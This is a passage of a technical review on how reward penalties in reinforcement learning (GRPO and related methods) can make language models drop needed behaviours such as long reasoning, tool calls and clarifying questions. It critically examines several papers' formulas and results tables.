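Here π(*o*) is the probability that the model produces rollout *o*, and *p*\* is a target distribution that gives more probability to rollouts with higher rewards. The sum weights each rollout by how often the model produces it, so leaving out a good rollout adds nothing to the sum directly. The model can do well by concentrating on a single successful strategy, which is why people call this objective *mode-seeking*. Swapping π and *p*\* gives the forward KL divergence, which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability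 to a rollout that is likely under the target. But minimising it exactly would require samples from *p*\*, which nobody can draw for long pieces of text.

Mode-seeking could be a particular problem for questions if each training task has a fixed answer. Suppose the user in one training task always means the second folder. An attempt that deletes that folder without asking always gets a reward of 1, while one that asks first gets 0.9. Repeated training on that task favours guessing the second folder, even though that guess would be wrong half the time in new projects.

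Li and colleagues propose *distribution-matching policy optimization* (DMPO), which adds a second term to the GRPO objective. It gives each rollout in a group a target share that depends on its reward,

$$p(o_i)=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

and penalises the squared difference between this share and the model's own relative preference for the rollout. In the earlier example of four attempts at the two-folder task, the targets with α = 1 are about 28% for each of the two attempts that asked, 31% for the correct guess and 12% for the wrong one. Asking keeps more than half of the total.

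On text versions of ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route between cities, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a reference solver's, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. DMPO scored 43.1% to GRPO's 38.4% on visual versions, and averaged 44.5% to GRPO's 42.5% on mathematics benchmarks. These gains in solution quality are modest, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether a rare behaviour survives a penalty. DMPO can only assign shares to rollouts the model has sampled, so it could help preserve questions that still appear in some groups but couldn't bring back questions that have stopped appearing.

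GRPO's KL term penalises drift from the reference model, but Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't prevent the model from concentrating on one high-reward strategy. It is also weak against a direct penalty. The policy that best balances reward against the KL term multiplies the reference model's odds of asking by *e*^(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward for asking minus the reward for not asking, and β is the weight of the KL term. On a clear task with a penalty of 0.1, Δ is −0.1, so a reference rate of 30% falls to about 3.4% when β is 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, and to about 0.002% when β is 0.01.

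With normalisation, even the larger β of 0.04 does almost nothing to preserve asking. If every attempt at a clear task succeeds, the gap in advantage between asking and not asking is at least 2, and *e*^(−2/0.04) is effectively zero. This calculation covers only tasks where questions are unnecessary, but because the agent uses the same parameters for other tasks, it can also ask less when questions are needed.

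### An experiment with long reasoning

Attempts to make models reason more briefly provide a much larger test than the toy model. Models such as Qwen3 write out their reasoning before they answer, often at needless length, although hard problems need some of that reasoning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. In their main comparison, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. They varied β, which here is the weight on the length of wrong answers and is unrelated to the KL term.

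Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark, using 5,553 tokens on average. The table gives accuracy and mean tokens during training.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
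| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Four of the five runs collapsed. At step 400 all of them looked successful, and the second had halved its tokens while losing only one point of accuracy. The models then kept cutting tokens until they removed reasoning they needed.

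Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers is the primary cause of the collapse, because all three runs with β above 0 collapsed. The table is only weak evidence for this. One of the two runs with β = 0 also collapsed, and it finished with the lowest accuracy of all five. If β made no difference and one run survived by luck, there would still be a 40% chance that the surviving run had β = 0.

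The paper is also inconsistent about what the runs penalised. Its reward table gives a wrong answer of length ℓ a reward of −β(1 − ℓ/*L*), where *L* is the maximum length, so longer wrong answers lose less. Its theoretical analysis uses −βℓ, under which they lose more. If the table is accurate, the explanation based on penalising length cannot apply to these runs. The results fit the table slightly better, because the run with the largest β took longest to collapse, but single runs can't establish which formula was used.

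Their account of the mechanism also overstates the effect of normalisation. They argue that the advantages grow without limit when all answers in a group are wrong and nearly equal in length, but their own calculation for two answers gives advantages of exactly +1 and −1, however small the difference is. Wang notes that a normalised score among *n* values cannot exceed (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is 3.75 for a group of 16. Normalisation is still harmful, because it keeps the pressure at full strength as the differences shrink.

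The brevity bonus for correct answers is at least as likely a cause, because all five runs had it. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem, about 18.5% of groups of 16 answers will be entirely correct, and in those groups only the bonus distinguishes one answer from another. Even if the model has only a 20% chance, just 2.8% of groups will be entirely wrong.

Lee and colleagues also compared a wider range of reward designs. All eight methods that they class as applying a continuous length signal to wrong answers collapsed, but only one of the six others did. One method that subtracted 0.3ℓ/*L* from the reward for every answer, right or wrong, ended at 68.0% accuracy with 561 tokens. But another collapsed method, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer a flat −1 according to their own formula, and rewards brevity only in correct ones. It fell to 55.8%. Training on correctness alone kept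 accuracy at 88.8% and still cut tokens by 26%, so rewards for brevity can cause collapse, but it is unclear how much the treatment of wrong answers matters.

The proposed remedy, ACOER, rewards brevity only in correct answers and adjusts the reward during training. It compares each answer's length with 85% of a running average for recent correct answers, or with 512 tokens if that is larger. The weight on brevity starts at 0.02 and rises by 2% at a time, but falls by 5% if average accuracy has dropped by two percentage points or more over the last 100 steps. After 1,200 steps, the model solved 88.4% of MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, a cut of 62%.

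That result is good, but it appears to come from a single run, and one run with β = 0 also avoided collapse without any of these adjustments. Accuracy fell where reasoning matters most, from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels. A control based on average accuracy would also protect rare behaviours poorly. If 1% of tasks need a question, an assistant that stops asking questions loses at most one percentage point of average accuracy, too little to trigger the correction.

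Other experiments suggest that collapse is avoidable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Step-GRPO*, penalise the number of reasoning steps instead of tokens, using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to mark where one step ends and another begins. A correct answer with *k* steps has its reward for accuracy multiplied by

$$1-0.5\tanh\left(\frac{k-\mu}{\mu}\right)$$

where μ is the average number of steps among the correct answers in its group. Wrong answers carry no charge for length. Chen and colleagues also cut a rollout short during training once the model is confident of a tentative answer.

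They compared this with plain GRPO and with a token-length penalty on six benchmarks. Token use is relative to the original model.

| Model | Original accuracy | Plain GRPO | Token-length penalty | Step-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.9% | 80.9%, 90% of tokens | 78.4%, 53% of tokens | 82.1%, 68% of tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.3% | 79.3%, 87% of tokens | 77.6%, 53% of tokens | 79.1%, 69% of tokens |
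| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.2% | 66.1%, 88% of tokens | 60.7%, 58% of tokens | 63.2%, 70% of tokens |

The token-length penalty lowered scores by up to 1.7 points compared with the original models, far less than the collapse Lee and colleagues saw at the smallest of these sizes. The two experiments used different penalties, data and group sizes (5 rollouts with the token-length penalty and 16 in Lee and colleagues' experiment), so we can't tell from this comparison which difference prevented collapse. Chen and colleagues also used a KL term with a coefficient of 0.01.

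Step-GRPO was more accurate than the token-length penalty at every model size, but it cut fewer tokens and beat plain GRPO only on the largest model. Its most striking result was on the AIME 2025 competition with Qwen3-8B, where it scored 73.3% against 60.0% for the token-length penalty, a difference of four questions out of 30. Part of the benefit may come from cutting rollouts short, which gives the model examples of brief, correct reasoning it might not have produced by itself.

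## What happens to tool calls when they are penalised?

Tool calls are easier to study than questions to a user, because a program can count the calls and run the tools without a person. Researchers have used several kinds of reward to discourage tool calls, and the number of calls usually falls sharply. It is harder to tell whether the calls that disappeared were unnecessary.

### Multiplying the reward by a score for economy

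One early method is Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC), by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* Its reward is a product:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}}\times r_{\text{tool}}$$

Wang and colleagues calculate the reward by multiplying two scores. The first is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is at most 1 and shrinks as the agent makes more tool calls than it needs. A wrong answer earns 0 however few calls the agent makes, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early. When they added the two scores instead, the agent raised its reward by making fewer tool calls without answering correctly.

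OTC has two versions. The simpler one uses PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO that usually takes its baseline from a second trained model instead of a group average. For *m* calls,

$$r_{\text{tool}}=\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right)$$

where *c* is the maximum number of calls, 4 in the search experiments. A correct answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. A first search therefore pays only if it multiplies the chance of a correct answer by more than about 1.15. Raising that chance from 40% to 50% is worth a search, but raising it from 90% to 100% is not.

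The GRPO version compares *m* with *n*, the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt at the same question so far. If *n* is 0, the formula above applies. Otherwise the score simplifies to

$$r_{\text{tool}}=\sin\left(\frac{m\pi}{m+n}\right)$$

which equals 1 when *m* = *n*. A question that takes two searches then carries no penalty for two. But a single lucky guess sets *n* to 0, and from then on every search on that question loses reward. In the two-folder example, where a guess is right half the time, this would happen almost at once.

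Wang and colleagues compared OTC with a version of the same training that rewarded only correct answers. The models searched for facts (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) or ran code to solve competition mathematics problems (AIME).

| Model, algorithm and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, OTC | Calls, correctness only | Calls, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO, Natural Questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
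| 7B, PPO, HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |
| 3B, PPO, Natural Questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, PPO, HotpotQA | 27.9% | 26.0% | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| 7B, GRPO, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 7B, GRPO, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B, GRPO, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The paper's headline saving of 68.3% comes from the top row. With GRPO, OTC also raised accuracy on both search tests at both model sizes, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. Part of the saving in searches may come from the prompt, which in the OTC runs told the model to make every search count. Sun and colleagues found that such wording reduces calls without any training. But the mathematics runs kept the original prompt, and calls still fell by half or more.

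The 3B model trained with PPO seems to have learned to search once, whatever the question. It averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches per question on each of seven question sets, whether the questions asked for one fact or required linking several. Its accuracy fell on six sets and stayed level on the other. The 7B model was more selective, averaging 1.04 searches on Natural Questions and 1.94 on MuSiQue, whose questions link several facts. It beat its baseline on all five sets from outside its training data. This fits the earlier argument that the same penalty does less damage to an agent that can recognise when it needs the behaviour, although two models are a small sample.

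An unchanged average can also hide losses. On Natural Questions, the 7B model was right and its PPO baseline wrong on 6.45% of questions, while the baseline was right and the model wrong on 6.92%. Two separately trained models will always disagree on some questions, so these figures don't show how many of the losses came from skipping a search.

### Easing the penalty on hard problems

Fang and Sun (2026) argue in *AdaTIR* that OTC hurts performance on hard problems because it penalises calls at every level of difficulty. They compare their method with OTC on AIME, using a 1.5B mathematics model.

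| Method | Call limit | AIME 2024 | Calls | AIME 2025 | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC's baseline | 3 | 23.3% | 2.2 | 23.3% | 2.3 |
| OTC | 3 | 20.0% | 1.1 | 20.0% | 1.1 |
| AdaTIR's baseline | 1 | 26.7% | 0.9 | 26.7% | 1.0 |
| AdaTIR | 1 | 33.3% | 0.5 | 26.7% | 0.7 |

This is weaker evidence against OTC than it looks. OTC's code wasn't public, so Fang and Sun copied its published results instead of running OTC themselves, and the two methods had different call limits. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so OTC lost one problem per contest and AdaTIR gained two in one contest.

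AdaTIR measures a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts in the group that fail, and it penalises tool calls only in correct attempts at problems where more than 20% of attempts succeed. In a group of 16, four successes are enough to make a problem "easy". However, the agent has access to the tool in all of these attempts. If it always solves a problem by running code and would always fail without it, AdaTIR still treats the problem as easy and penalises the calls. The agent should keep making them because attempts without code fail, but only while correctness counts for more than making fewer calls.

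Fang and Sun protect that priority with *clipped advantage shaping*. They compute one advantage for accuracy and another for economy, limit the second by the size of the first, and add them:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{acc}}+0.9\,r_i^{\text{acc}}\,\mathrm{clip}\big(A_i^{\text{eff}},\,-0.99|A_i^{\text{acc}}|-\eta,\;0.99|A_i^{\text{acc}}|+\eta\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and η is a positive constant. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts are correct, and six of those 12 ran code once. Each correct attempt has an accuracy advantage of 0.58. Without clipping, the economy term would bring the six that ran code down to −0.58, so training would discourage them. With clipping, they get +0.06 and the other six get +1.09, ignoring η. The agent still learns to prefer working without code, but training no longer discourages correct attempts that used it. When all 16 attempts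 succeed, the accuracy advantage is zero and the penalty can't exceed 0.9η, so normalisation no longer magnifies a small penalty to full strength.

Fang and Sun tested the clipping by training a version without it. Tool calls fell from 0.90 to 0.33 per problem on AIME 2024 and from 0.97 to 0.27 on AIME 2025, and training became unstable near step 1,100. They conclude that the unclipped penalty suppressed calls the model needed. The accuracy scores barely support this, and the instability is better evidence for clipping. Out of 60 problems, the model trained without any penalty solved 16, the unclipped version solved 15 and the clipped version solved 18.

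In the main experiments, AdaTIR nearly eliminated code calls on grade-school mathematics. The 7B model went from 0.83 calls per problem to 0.02, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024 it kept most of its calls (2.02 fell to 1.45) and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%, but on AMC 2023, an easier contest, accuracy fell by 2.4 points. With tools switched off, AdaTIR also beat its baseline by 4.8 points on AIME 2024, so the penalised model had probably learned to do some of the work it used to need the tool for.

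Search gave a different result. A 3B model trained with AdaTIR cut its searches only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.3%. Fang and Sun suggest that factual questions need outside information more often, and that 200 training steps were too few for the penalty to have much effect.

### Calls that fade without a penalty

Tool calls can also drop sharply when nobody penalises them. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use tools on images, and calls fell from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 steps. The paper interprets this as the model learning to be selective, but a model that had learned to avoid tools could show the same fall.

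Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, distinguish between these possibilities for a tool that crops an image and enlarges the crop. They trained Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL on about 15,000 questions with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and using no KL term. Only Qwen3-VL had learned to use the tool before this training. Every 80 updates, they tested each model on six benchmarks, both with and without the tool.

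Let *F* be the questions that the model gets wrong without the tool, and *S* those it gets right. Let *c* mean that it calls the tool when the tool is available. The difference in accuracy between the two tests then splits exactly into four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}G=\;&P(F)\,P(c\mid F)\,P(\text{right}\mid c,F)\;+\;P(F)\,P(\text{no }c\mid F)\,P(\text{right}\mid \text{no }c,F)\\&-P(S)\,P(c\mid S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid c,S)\;-\;P(S)\,P(\text{no }c\mid S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{no }c,S)\end{aligned}$$

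The first term, *call gain*, covers failures that the model corrects after calling the tool. The third, *call harm*, covers right answers that become wrong after the model calls the tool. The second and fourth, *schema gain* and *schema harm*, cover answers that change without a call, because the tool's description in the prompt has altered the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. With the tool, it zooms in on 20 of the 40 failures and corrects 10. It also zooms in on 20 of the 60 successes and gets 4 wrong. Leaving out the schema terms, the tool adds 6 points. It would add nothing if the model stopped zooming entirely, and 10 points if the model stopped zooming only on the 60 successes. Total calls and overall accuracy don't distinguish these cases well, but the four terms do. *P*(*c* | *F*) is close to needed-use recall, except that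 *F* includes some questions that zooming can't fix.

Before training, the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 48.4% to 42.2% and raised Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 61.2%. During training, both models improved mostly by getting better at answering without the tool. Call gain rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, and it declined throughout in Qwen3-VL. Call harm declined in both models later in training. Some loss of call gain is natural, because a model that fails less often has fewer failures left to correct, but the models also improved little at using the tool on the questions that remained hard.

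Ma and colleagues then examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool both before and after training. On three of the benchmarks, the model also got 370 of these wrong when the tool was available, and in 271 of those it never called the tool. Two of the researchers inspected 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. They didn't test whether forcing the calls would improve the answers, and some would still have been wrong because the model cropped the wrong area or misread a good crop. Still, the model was skipping many reasonable calls even though the reward didn't penalise calling.

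They also repeated the training once without the tool and once with 0.1 added to the reward for each correct answer that used it. In Qwen2.5-VL, training without the tool drove calls close to zero when the tool became available again at test time. The bonus increased calls both on questions the model would have failed without the tool and on ones it would have got right, so it raised call gain and call harm together. In Qwen3-VL, which had already learned to use the tool, the habit was much harder to change in either direction, and all three kinds of training gave similar results.

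Training without the tool never penalised a call, because the model could not make one. Qwen2.5-VL's calls probably faded because the updates that improved direct answering also changed what it did when it had a tool. Similarly, in the toy model with shared parameters, training on clear tasks reduced the number of questions it asked when it needed to. An agent trained on many tasks where a behaviour is unavailable could lose that behaviour in the same way, particularly if it has only just learned it.

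### Teaching the tool before rewarding the answer

If models are most likely to stop using unfamiliar tools, teaching them those tools first should help. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ToolsRL, which trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images. In the first stage, the reward depends on using the tool correctly, for example by turning a document the right way up or zooming in on the relevant object. In the second stage, it depends on the answer and its format, with no bonus for calling tools.

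Without the first stage, the model stayed near one call per sample. With it, the model made between three and five, even though the second stage used the same reward. The results on scanned documents, most of which Dong and colleagues had rotated or flipped, come closer than most to testing a need for the tool:

| Training | Score on the documents |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Answer reward only | 62.6 |
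| Answer reward plus a bonus for using any tool | 71.1 |
| Answer and tool rewards together, in one stage | 58.1 |
| ToolsRL, in two stages | 77.3 |

The model trained on answers alone appears to have missed helpful rotations. But Dong and colleagues gave ToolsRL 200 more training steps and extra information about correct tool use, so the missing calls may not account for all of its 14.7-point lead. Making more calls didn't help unless they were the right ones. A variant whose first stage rewarded any good call, whether or not the model used the result, made very many calls but scored only 60.3.

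ToolsRL's advantage was also small or absent on tasks where the model could already see enough to answer. On one set of high-resolution images, ToolsRL scored 91.2%, compared with 92.2% for the model trained on answers alone.

### When fewer calls do no harm

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) provide the best evidence that tool calls can become less frequent without harm. They trained Mini-o3, a model that had already learned to zoom in on images, on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional scenes. They excluded attempts that exceeded the turn limit instead of counting them as failures, which removed one hidden penalty on long attempts with many calls.

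| Training | Attempts that used the tool, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | about 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned throughout | 0% to 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | about 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Answer reward plus encouragement to vary | about 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Tool banned, plus encouragement to vary | 0% to 0% | 57.8% |

Before this training, Mini-o3 scored 54.5%, so accuracy rose while tool use almost disappeared. Raising tool use to 100% added only 0.7 points. The agent with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question but kept cropping much the same areas. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern with a second bonus, taken from Pixel Reasoner, and the methods ranked similarly on questions about medical images.

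The most accurate version had an extra term in its objective that favoured more varied output whenever variety fell below a target. It ended up using the tool in only 3% of attempts. The same term did not improve the accuracy of an agent that never had the tool. Kim and colleagues conclude that tools can act as scaffolding, helping a model learn and then becoming unnecessary. The 5.1-point gap between the two agents with the variety term supports this better than the 1.1-point gap between the two without it, since the smaller gap could easily come from chance differences between runs.

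Ma and colleagues found no sign of scaffolding in their setting. Tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4% after training that never offered it and 63.6% after training that did. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. The two studies used different tasks, and neither shows that early tool use helps in general.

Neither a fall in calls nor a rise in average accuracy shows whether a penalty did harm. Kim and colleagues report accuracy only over the whole benchmark, so their results don't show whether the penalised model began to miss any questions that required zooming.

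### Which experiments vary the strength of the pressure?

Most of these experiments compare methods that differ in several ways at once. A more direct test varies only how strongly training discourages calls. *AdaVDR* (2026) did this with an agent that researches questions about videos. Its reward gives full weight to necessary calls and less weight to calls the agent could have skipped, so lowering that second weight discourages avoidable calls more strongly.

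| Weight on bypassable calls | VideoDR accuracy | Calls | VDR-EE accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61.0% | 9.10 | 50.8% | 10.50 |
| 0.3 | 63.0% | 9.55 | 52.4% | 11.05 |
| 0.4 | 64.0% | 10.10 | 54.0% | 11.65 |
| 0.5 | 66.0% | 10.67 | 55.2% | 12.26 |
| 0.6 | 62.0% | 11.75 | 52.0% | 13.40 |

Reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 cut calls by only about 15%, but accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points on both tests. Raising the weight to 0.6, which encouraged more calls, also reduced accuracy. In another direct comparison, *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) found that a moderate penalty improved accuracy, but it warns that a very large one may reduce it.

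A penalty can help an agent solve more tasks as well as make fewer calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises calls only after the agent exceeds a budget that grows with the task. If the reference solution takes four calls, the first six are not penalised. Removing this penalty lowered the combined results on three benchmarks by about 9 points. The paper argues that a budget without the extra calls would punish legitimate exploration on complex tasks.

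The studies also differ in how much they reveal about needed calls:

| Study | What it compares | How it measures accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVDR | Five strengths of pressure | Overall |
| Learning When Not to Act | Several penalty strengths | Overall |
| OTC | Penalty against no penalty | Overall, plus questions won and lost |
| AdaTIR | Methods, and one penalty with and without clipping | Overall, on easier and harder tests |
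| Ma and colleagues | Tool absent, available or rewarded | Separately for questions failed without the tool |
| ToolsRL | Answer reward with and without earlier tool training | Includes documents that are hard to read without rotation |
| Kim and colleagues | Tool banned, available or rewarded | Overall |

The two comparisons that vary the strength of the pressure measure overall accuracy, and the two that look most closely at whether the tool is needed don't penalise calls. None of them increases a penalty step by step and tests the agent each time on the same set of tasks that the model can solve only with the tool. Such an experiment would show how strong the penalty can get before the agent begins to lose the calls it needs.

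## What happens to clarifying questions and requests for human help?

When a model asks a user a question, somebody has to answer it, so developers train models on simulated users or on judgements of single replies. Judging single replies can unintentionally discourage questions.

### Preference data that disfavours questions

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared language models with people in three kinds of conversation: online emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. They took 100 conversations of each kind, showed a model everything before one of the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's messages, and had it write that message. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model versions for three *grounding acts*, which help people check that they understand each other: asking what something meant (clarification), asking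 for more detail (follow-up) and signalling understanding (acknowledgement).

GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain such an act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3.05% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

A model could match the human rate and still ask in the wrong places, so Shaikh and colleagues also measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

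$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the model and the person made the same choice about whether to use the act, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa comes closer to needed-use recall than a simple rate does, but it assumes the person asked at the right moments. On clarification in emotional support, two people reached a kappa of about 0.48, while no model exceeded 0.13.

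To find out which stage of training was responsible, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations and then applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a form of preference tuning that learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies. The amount of fine-tuning did not correlate with kappa. During DPO, kappa fell as training continued, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarification, averaging −0.79.

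That average is weaker evidence that DPO reduced clarifying questions than it seems, because it measures agreement with people rather than how often the model asked. The share of messages asking for clarification was 0.47% before DPO and 0.93% after it, a difference within the margin of error. DPO also started from the fine-tuning checkpoint, out of ten, that agreed best with people. That checkpoint's score was probably partly luck, so some decline was likely anyway. The human supporters probably asked for clarification only a few dozen times in the sample.

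A second test used Llama 7B models that others had trained on human preferences. After PPO, the frequency of grounding acts fell by an average of 7.0% and kappa by 39.0%. After DPO, frequency fell by 12.1% and kappa by 42.5%. The models still used these acts fairly often, but much less often where people did. These averages combine all three acts, so they don't show how far questions alone declined.

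The preference data is a plausible cause. In UltraFeedback, the synthetic dataset used in the Mistral experiment, 13.77% of preferred replies contain a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. Training on these pairs therefore implicitly penalises questions.

A prompt that encouraged all three acts didn't fix the problem. It raised GPT-3.5's follow-up questions from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, well above the human rate of 27.9%. The model also began to ask for clarification, but its agreement with people on when to do so was slightly worse than chance.

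### Scoring a question by what follows it

A rater who compares single replies judges a clarifying question before anyone has answered it. If an agent is told to delete a folder and guesses the one the rater had in mind, its reply looks perfect, and asking which folder the user meant looks like a delay.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), by Zhang, Knox and Choi, uses "double-turn preferences", which compare replies by what happens after the user's next message. On question-answering tasks, models trained this way did better than models trained on ordinary single-turn labels, and the method could also teach them when to ask. In the two-folder case, asking would score 1 whichever folder the user meant, while guessing would average 0.5. On a clear request, asking and acting immediately would both score 1, so a developer would still need to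 penalise the extra turn.

*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, extends the idea to the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, a simulator plays out ways the conversation could continue, and the reward is the average score of the results:

$$\mathrm{MR}=\mathbb{E}_{t^f\sim P(t^f\mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j}\cup t^f\mid g)\big]$$

Here $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t^f$ is a simulated continuation, and $R^*$ scores the whole conversation against the user's goal *g*. In the earlier rule, scoring replies this way changes *V* from negative to positive for a needed question. However, a simulated user who always replies promptly and correctly makes questions look more valuable than they would be to a busy person.

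Preference tuning can also encourage questions if the preference pairs favour them. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that makes bookings for simulated users. In each pair, the preferred conversation clarified an ambiguous request and succeeded, and the rejected one skipped the clarification and failed. DPO on these pairs raised the share of tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed from 25.6% to 45.7%. They measured completed tasks rather than questions, but the result suggests the preferences matter more than the algorithm.

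Newer models do ask questions. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains its Claude models to ask when a task is ambiguous. When Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) prompted GPT-5 to ask about incomplete bug reports, it averaged 5.1 questions per report. But only about 37% of its questions were about missing details that the complete report contained, so its main weakness in that test was choosing what to ask.

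### A game in which the second question disappears

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses a game that penalises each question. A shopper in a recorded dialogue says something like "How highly rated is that one?", and the model has to identify the object the shopper means. It sees the dialogue and a list of candidates, with details such as brand, price and position but not colour. At each turn it either names an object, which ends the game, or asks about one attribute, and a scripted user replies truthfully. Naming the right object adds 1 to the score, naming a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The model can ask at most three questions.

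With two candidates left, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.1, so the best policy is to ask. If a trained model stops asking too soon, the problem is in the learning, not the reward.

The model can easily tell whether it needs to ask a first question, because an unambiguous request comes with a list of only one object. It is harder to tell whether it needs a second, because the list stays the same after each reply and the model has to work out which objects the reply has ruled out. The model also gets little practice at asking a second question. Of the 11,082 training episodes, 7,405 need no question, 2,613 need one, 840 need two and 177 need three or more. The other 47 can't be settled by any series of questions.

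Every method used Qwen2.5-7B. On its own, this model replied with a question of some kind in 51.9% of the unambiguous test episodes and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Of the 368 opening replies that counted as questions on a development set, at least 234 offered further help, such as adding an item to the cart, and only 6 asked which object the user meant. Counting question marks can therefore badly overstate how often a model seeks information, and the UltraFeedback figures also count questions of every kind.

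Khebour and Krishnaswamy first trained the model to imitate an oracle, a program that knows the right object and always asks the question that best narrows the list. They added 18,600 synthetic episodes to this training because episodes that need several questions are scarce. They then applied reinforcement learning to the imitation model, using only real episodes and five random seeds per method. The methods included GRPO, which made four attempts at each episode, their own method, BACE, and an older one, ArCHer, which trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each whole message.

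| Method | Mean reward | Right number of questions when two are needed | Right number when three or more are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model told never to ask | 0.584 | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation | 0.938 | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 83.3% |

The last column also includes a few episodes that no questions can resolve.

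Models trained with GRPO kept asking a first question on every seed. On one seed, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes, and by the end of training it asked only one question before answering in 84% of the episodes that needed more. It still scored 0.881 because fewer than a tenth of test episodes need more than one question.

On the development set, the GRPO models left 20% of ambiguous episodes without a question, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points across seeds. Five models would produce exactly those figures if one never asked on ambiguous episodes and the other four always did. This would be complete extinction in one model, but it contradicts the test results, in which all five models ask. The two sets contain similar dialogues, so one of the tables is probably wrong.

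Group normalisation may explain how GRPO lost the second question. Suppose two candidates remain after the first. An attempt that asks again earns 0.8, a correct guess earns 0.9 and a wrong guess earns −1.1. If three attempts ask and the fourth guesses, the advantages are:

| Result of the guess | Each attempt that asks | The guess |
|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | +0.58 | −1.73 |

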